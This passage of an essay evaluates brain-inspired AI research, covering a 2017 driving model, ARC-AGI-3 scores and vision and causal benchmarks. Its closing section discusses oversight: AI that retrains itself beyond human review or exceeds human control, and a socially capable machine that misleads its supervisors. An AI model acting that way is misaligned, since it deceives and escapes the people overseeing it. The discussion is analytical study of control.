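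The group tested steering only in a simulator, on a two-lane road at about 40 km/h. They placed obstacles 50 to 200 m ahead and compared the car's path with that of DeepDriving, a 2015 system that steers with a simple hand-written formula. They reported that their model changed lanes smoothly and stayed close to the ideal curve, but they showed this in plotted paths and gave no error figures or collision counts.

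Some of the training data for steering also came from the simulator. Chen and colleagues explained that real drivers may act differently in the same situation, which makes it harder for a network to learn from them. Using simulated data was a sensible engineering decision, but it weakens the claim that the model learned human driving, because part of what it copied was a programmed driver.

None of these tests isolates the benefit of the brain-inspired parts. DeepDriving differs from the new model in several ways, so the smoother path could come from the memory, the learned steering or the training data. A better experiment would give the same network only the latest map instead of the last 20, and count how often each version leaves its lane. Another would keep the memory but replace the map with raw image features. The paper shows that a system with these parts could do some basic driving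 tasks in 2017, but without such comparisons it doesn't show that imitating the brain made the system better.

### Inventing rare scenes

Chen and colleagues left abnormal traffic events to future work. Such events are a problem for any system that learns from recordings, because a team can drive for months without filming a child running out from behind a bus. Even ordinary mistakes are scarce, since human drivers rarely let a car point far away from its lane. To supply examples of these mistakes, the group treated the road as a flat plane, calculated the distance to each point on it, and redrew the image as a camera at a different angle would have seen it. This works for lane markings but distorts anything that stands up from the road.

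The 2017 survey proposed a more ambitious solution, generating rare road scenes with adversarial networks. One network, the generator, turns random numbers into images, while a second, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real photographs. The two train against each other, and if training succeeds, the generated scenes become hard to tell from real ones.

The method is weak on rare events, though, because the discriminator rewards images that resemble the training photographs. If hardly any of those show a child running into the road, the generator is unlikely to produce one. A convincing image also doesn't show how the car should respond. The proposal would be useful if cars trained on generated scenes did better on real rare events that the designers had held back from training. It doesn't depend on a model of human cognition, although people do something similar when they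 imagine what might come out from behind a parked bus.

### Brain-inspired driving and the systems of 2026

The Xi'an researchers later outlined a broader framework for driving, with selective attention and a mechanism that responds to events. The framework would link objects and drivable areas by association and use traffic maps as well as sensors. Other engineers have tried to copy the brain more literally, with pulse-based networks.

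*SDPAD* (2026) is a recent example that uses pulses at every stage from the sensors to the planned path. According to its review of earlier work, such networks have become competitive at recognising images and finding objects. In driving, they have mostly done perception with a single kind of sensor, in "open-loop" tests, where the network's output doesn't affect its next input. These tests can hide serious faults, because a network that steers slightly too far left still gets the next recorded image, whereas on a road the error would grow. Few driving systems use pulses throughout, so in late 2026 this is still a research direction.

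Mainstream driving systems have developed differently. *Current Status and Development Trends of Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a move from hand-written rules and earlier deep learning towards world models, helped by end-to-end networks and vision-language-action models. A world model predicts how a scene will change, for instance if the car brakes or pulls out. A vision-language-action model combines camera images with a language model's knowledge and outputs a driving action. EMMA, a research model that Waymo described in 2024, takes camera images and a navigation instruction in ordinary text and produces a planned path.

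The end-to-end approach no longer has the limitations that Chen and colleagues criticized. Its networks can now take instructions and use earlier moments, and they learned to do so without a component representing the motor cortex. Zheng's group was right that a driving system needs memory, a sense of where it is going and some internal picture of the road. A world model does part of what they designed the cognitive map to do, but it learns most of its picture from data, whereas engineers chose the slots in the 2017 map in advance. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) still use the language of cognition in *Towards driving agents*, which reviews end-to-end driving as an evolution of "cognitive architectures".

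China's main approach also departs from the human model, by connecting vehicles, roads and cloud computing. Zhang and colleagues contrast this system with the self-reliant cars favoured in Europe and America. A roadside sensor in such a network could alert a car to a cyclist approaching behind a building, where no human driver could see them. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, thought cameras alone were promising because people can drive by sight.

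## What cognitive models would add on the way to general AI

Zheng's hopes for cognitive models extend beyond driving to general AI, which can learn and act across many domains. In the 2017 survey, Zheng and colleagues measured AI by its strength, extension and capacity. These terms are loose, but they separate how well a machine does one thing from how many other things it can do. Watson, AlphaGo and IBM's chess computer Deep Blue were each very strong at one task. Zheng and colleagues argued that none of them could make itself more intelligent by thinking, and that engineers would not reach general AI simply by combining existing methods. They also held that machines would never completely replace people.

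The first claim was about right for its time. Deep Blue and Watson got better when engineers improved them, and AlphaGo practised against itself only within a training procedure that people had designed. But in July 2025 Zheng told a conference that AI had begun to show a capacity for self-improvement. The claim about combining methods is harder to test, because nobody has said how different a method must be to count as new. The transformer was new in 2017, so in one sense the prediction came true, but the transformer isn't a model of human cognition.

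The claim about replacing people is partly a forecast and partly a value judgment. The forecast can turn out false one task at a time. But Zheng and colleagues also hold that machines exist to serve people, who therefore remain the judges of value, and no test score can refute that. If a machine did every job in a hospital better than the staff, patients would still have a say in which treatments were worth the side effects. This is a good reason to keep people in charge of decisions, as in the human-in-the-loop form, but it isn't a reason to build a model of human cognition. Zheng was still emphasising the human side in July 2026, when he said that companies might gain more from strengthening people's judgment, organisation and creativity than from competing on model performance, as Kankanews reported in *How Can Companies Face Fierce Competition in the Age of General AI?* (2026).

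### From model-driven to intention-driven AI

Zheng made that remark in a lecture on 2 July 2026 at a training academy for officials in Shanghai. According to Yu, he traced narrow AI back to Aristotle's syllogism, which showed that the form of reasoning can be separated from its content. Modern AI turns form into computation, and deep learning fits a function to data, for example to predict the next word in a text or the label for an image. Zheng said that such systems beat people in some areas but can't teach themselves across domains. He said they lack structured knowledge of the world as well as causal reasoning. He acknowledged that some models now check their own work, but warned that a hallucination can make an agent act wrongly.

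Calling a model a fitted function doesn't settle what it can do. A function that predicts the result of pulling a lever has to represent what the lever does, at least in the cases it gets right. Zheng himself said that models learn patterns of reasoning because these help them predict. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether they also learn about causes.

In the same lecture, Zheng described intention-driven intelligence as one path from narrow to general AI. He doesn't appear to have defined the term in print, and the clearest accounts are paraphrases of a speech he gave at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Song and Chen (2025), in *WAIC2025*, reported that he divided AI into four stages. In the first, people enter knowledge and rules. In the second, they choose the features a machine learns from. In the third, where Zheng placed current AI, deep learning works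 from raw data and labels. In the fourth, intention-driven stage, a machine takes a goal from people, perceives and understands the world as they do, and achieves general AI. Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter from an AI safety organisation, describes intention-driven systems as ones that understand goals, make plans, have causal understanding and interact with other AI agents.

If Song and Chen's version is accurate, calling intention-driven AI a path to general AI is nearly circular, because the fourth stage already includes general AI. Concordia AI's version is more useful because researchers can test each ability. By late 2026 AI agents routinely accepted goals, made plans and worked with other agents, so causal understanding is the main ability still in dispute. Neither version specifies how a machine should get these abilities, and a system could have all four without any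 part modelled on human thought.

Zheng's idea of embodied intelligence is also broad. It requires a closed loop in which a system senses its environment, acts, and improves from the result, perhaps by changing its own structure, whereas a thermostat senses and acts but doesn't learn. A humanoid robot is only one form such a system could take, and Zheng said the test is whether it solves a problem in the physical world, not whether it looks good in a demonstration. Asked about manufacturing, he described software that adjusts a production process, supervises quality like an inspection engineer, and shows the state of the factory in a digital copy. Faults that customers find later would be used to revise the design.

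The loop has a good argument behind it, because a machine that acts can run experiments, and observation alone can't answer some causal questions. It is less clear that learning about the physical world has to begin with the loop. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) previews a test of how well language models understand, plan and act in the real world. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75. These scores suggest that general-purpose models already have much of the knowledge needed for physical planning, though they don't show how a robot would do after a month in a factory, and the testers are already adding harder tasks.

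### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 directly tests Zheng's claim that current AI can't teach itself in new domains. Its simple turn-based games come without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every game, while the leading models scored under 1%.

Scores since then depend heavily on the setup. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup preserves the model's earlier reasoning between turns and condenses it when it gets long. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on the adapted one. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% in November, but only with the adapted setup (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). On the standard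 setup it scored 70.3%, according to an ARC Prize figure that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

The standard setup is better for comparing models because it treats every developer's model alike. The adapted setup is arguably a fairer comparison with people, since human players can remember more than a page of notes. Models improved enormously in eight months on both measures. GPT-6 Astra didn't win by trying everything, since it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

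The gap between the setups supports Zheng's emphasis on memory. About five weeks before ARC Prize published GPT-6 Astra's results, OpenAI had tripled an older model's score by keeping and condensing its reasoning, as it described in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, no leading model had passed the first level under the official setup, but OpenAI's model solved all six levels with these settings. The improvement came from retaining a record of earlier work, which any engineer might try, not from a theory of how people remember.

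These results are strong evidence against a general claim that current AI can't learn in unfamiliar settings, but they don't show that it can learn everything. ARC Prize defines general AI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and small games with a definite end cover only a fraction of those skills.

### Seeing reliably

Zheng's concern about reliability holds up better, especially for vision. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Small error rates add up, so a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent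 errors, gets four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers on the exam, and extra reasoning time helped much less with images than with text. Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five earlier models had failed at least once in four tries, so the error rates are higher than they would be on a random sample of easy questions. The exam provides little evidence for Zheng's explanation of unreliability, because only 8 of the 544 questions are about causes and counterfactuals.

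Other tests show a similar weakness. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classifies 8,573 failures by 24 models on intuitive judgments about images. Perception accounted for 53% of the failures, inferences about things not directly visible for 41%, and abstract reasoning for only 5%. The most common single fault was missing a decisive visual cue. Selective encoding, the first process in Zheng's account of intuition, is supposed to prevent this. When at least five models failed the same task, typically 80% of those models failed for the same reason, which suggests a weakness in how developers generally build or train these systems.

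Models may do especially badly when they have to look at an image repeatedly, guided by what they have just seen. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), three people averaged 96.1% on tasks such as counting separate regions, and the best model, GPT-5.5, got 10.6%. Developers have released much better models since that July test, so GPT-5.5's score is out of date. But the tasks require the repeated looking and checking that the 2017 survey put at the centre of cognitive computing.

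However, people aren't always the better model for a machine to copy. *FlowBench* (2026) tests judgments about where things are in space after a movement. On questions about which or how many objects are near something, people got 71.3% right and GPT-6 Astra got 85.6%, although they answered different sets of questions. People did worst when the movement changed the right answer. When that happened in questions about which object was further away, every mistake people made was to give the answer that had been right before the movement. A faithful copy of human spatial judgment would make this mistake too, and the models did better than people without any built-in module for three-dimensional geometry.

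General improvements also don't reach every visual skill equally. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra ranked first outright in 11 of 21 abilities but was behind Qwen-3.8-Max, a Chinese model, in perceiving colours. Before the testers added Astra, all eight models had failed 61.8% of the counting questions on all three attempts. Someone relying on such a system in a warehouse would need to know which skills it lacked, and they couldn't learn that from its overall score.

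### Finding causes and using them again

*Grounding Before Generalizing* (Xiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested causal learning with a virtual room that has seven levers and a locked door. Each attempt consists of two lever pushes and a try at the door, and the player has 30 attempts to find the three sequences that open it. In common-cause rooms, one lever unlocks three others, and any of these three then lets the door open. In common-effect rooms, any of three levers unlocks the same final lever. The rooms are mechanical versions of the survey's two causal schemas, and players learn by intervening as well as by watching.

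Four models from late 2025 played from a text description of the room. Xiang and colleagues compared them with 80 people from a 2018 study, 65% of whom found all three solutions. People needed 20.7 attempts on average, while Google's Gemini 3 Flash succeeded every time and needed 9.1. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also needed fewer attempts than people, and DeepSeek-V3.2 needed about as many. The claim that language models lack causal reasoning is therefore too strong, at least when they receive the relevant facts as text. Given only pictures, GPT-5.2 found all the solutions in 39% of common-cause rooms and 10% of common-effect rooms, though Gemini still succeeded every time.

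The second experiment tested transfer by giving the models the solutions to an earlier room with the same causal structure but different lever positions. People with experience of such a room found their first solution in the new one after 5.0 attempts, compared with 9.0 for people without it. No model found its first solution significantly faster. Once Gemini had found one solution, however, it needed only 1.1 attempts to find the second, down from 3.3. Xiang and colleagues concluded that people bring an abstract causal schema to a new room, whereas models need some experience of the room before they can apply what they know.

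Another explanation is that knowing the causal structure gives a player little help in finding the first solution, because it doesn't show which levers matter. Seven levers allow 42 ordered pairs, and only three of these open the door. Once a player has found one of the three, the structure helps a lot. In a common-cause room, for example, the player should keep the first lever and change the second. Gemini's results are close to what sensible use of the structure would produce. People's faster start may have come partly from practice in the earlier room, which the models had only read about.

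A model that approaches a task differently from people isn't necessarily worse at it. Without a hint, Gemini needed 4.8 attempts on average to find the first solution, slightly fewer than the people with experience. With the hint, it found all three solutions in 7.3 attempts, compared with their 13.9. The best evidence that models approach the task differently is that GPT-5.2 did much better in common-cause rooms and Claude succeeded more often in common-effect ones, while people did equally well in both. The experiment didn't vary scale or data, so it can't establish Xiang and colleagues' claim that neither explains the gap between people and models.

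### Built-in structure or general learning

Zheng's supporters can point to how GPT-6 Astra plays ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize observed that it turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models, writing their mechanics as logical rules and inventing a shorthand to track what was happening. This is close to the structured knowledge that Zheng says language models lack. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that AI needs such models, and in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) he called the result "extraordinarily" vindicating. He also expected the system to struggle with open-ended real-world tasks, where success is harder to verify than in a game. Zheng's supporters could add that the shared visual errors suggest current designs lack something, since more reasoning time does little to fix them.

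People who expect scale and general learning methods to be enough can agree that a capable machine needs a world model, but they would say that training can produce one without engineers building it in. FlowBench and the speed of progress on ARC-AGI-3 fit this view. But outsiders know little about how OpenAI built Astra, as Marcus complained. If its engineers deliberately trained it to write symbolic models, the result would be due partly to human design as well as to scale. The FlowBench researchers likewise couldn't tell whether scale, data or something else explained the models' advantage.

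The evidence on capability favours general learning, and a symbolic description of a game draws on logic at least as much as on psychology. Zheng's view is more plausible for vision. To support it there, its defenders would have to add a component based on how people look at a scene and show that it reduces errors more than the same amount of extra ordinary training would.

### Easier to control, or only more able

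Zheng's views also matter because Chinese leaders have heard them. He briefed the Politburo, 24 of the Communist Party's top officials, on AI in April 2025, according to Concordia AI. Official summaries of these sessions report the party leader's remarks but not the expert's, so Zheng's advice isn't public.

His speech at the World AI Conference three months later is better documented, and included one slide on safety and governance. According to Concordia AI, Zheng warned that AI would develop faster once it controlled its own training, and could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He also said that rushing to deploy AI might give a company or country a temporary advantage, but would probably weaken explainability and human oversight. Concordia AI noted that he hadn't previously spoken in public about the safety of the most advanced AI.

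The 2017 survey addresses the problem of control through the human-in-the-loop form, in which a person can step in when the system goes wrong. It argues for cognitive models mostly because they would make machines more capable. The kind of self-improvement Zheng described in 2025 makes supervision harder, because a radiologist can review the doubtful X-rays but nobody can review every change in a system that retrains itself quickly. A cognitive model would help with supervision only if it made the machine easier for its supervisors to understand.

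Cognitive models might make AI easier to oversee, because engineers can inspect a component with a known job, such as the cognitive map in the Xi'an driving model. People are also used to predicting other people, so a machine that made human mistakes might surprise its supervisors less. *Human–Machine Hybrid Augmented Intelligence* goes further and presents both forms of hybrid-augmented intelligence as a trustworthy way to develop AI.

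But resemblance to people doesn't guarantee any of this. Intuition comes without reasons, and people often give wrong explanations of their own choices. A neural network trained to imitate intuition would be as hard to interpret as any other network. Better social reasoning could also make a machine harder to supervise, because a system that can work out what its supervisors believe is better able to mislead them.

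Memory has a similar drawback. In the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup, a model depends on notes it writes for itself, while the adapted setup preserves reasoning that ARC Prize describes as opaque. Scores rose sharply when models could keep this reasoning. A cognitive model could likewise make a machine more capable but harder to understand. Researchers could check by asking supervisors to predict the machine's failures with and without the cognitive model. If the machine became more capable but the predictions got no better, the cognitive model would have added to the problem Zheng described in 2025.
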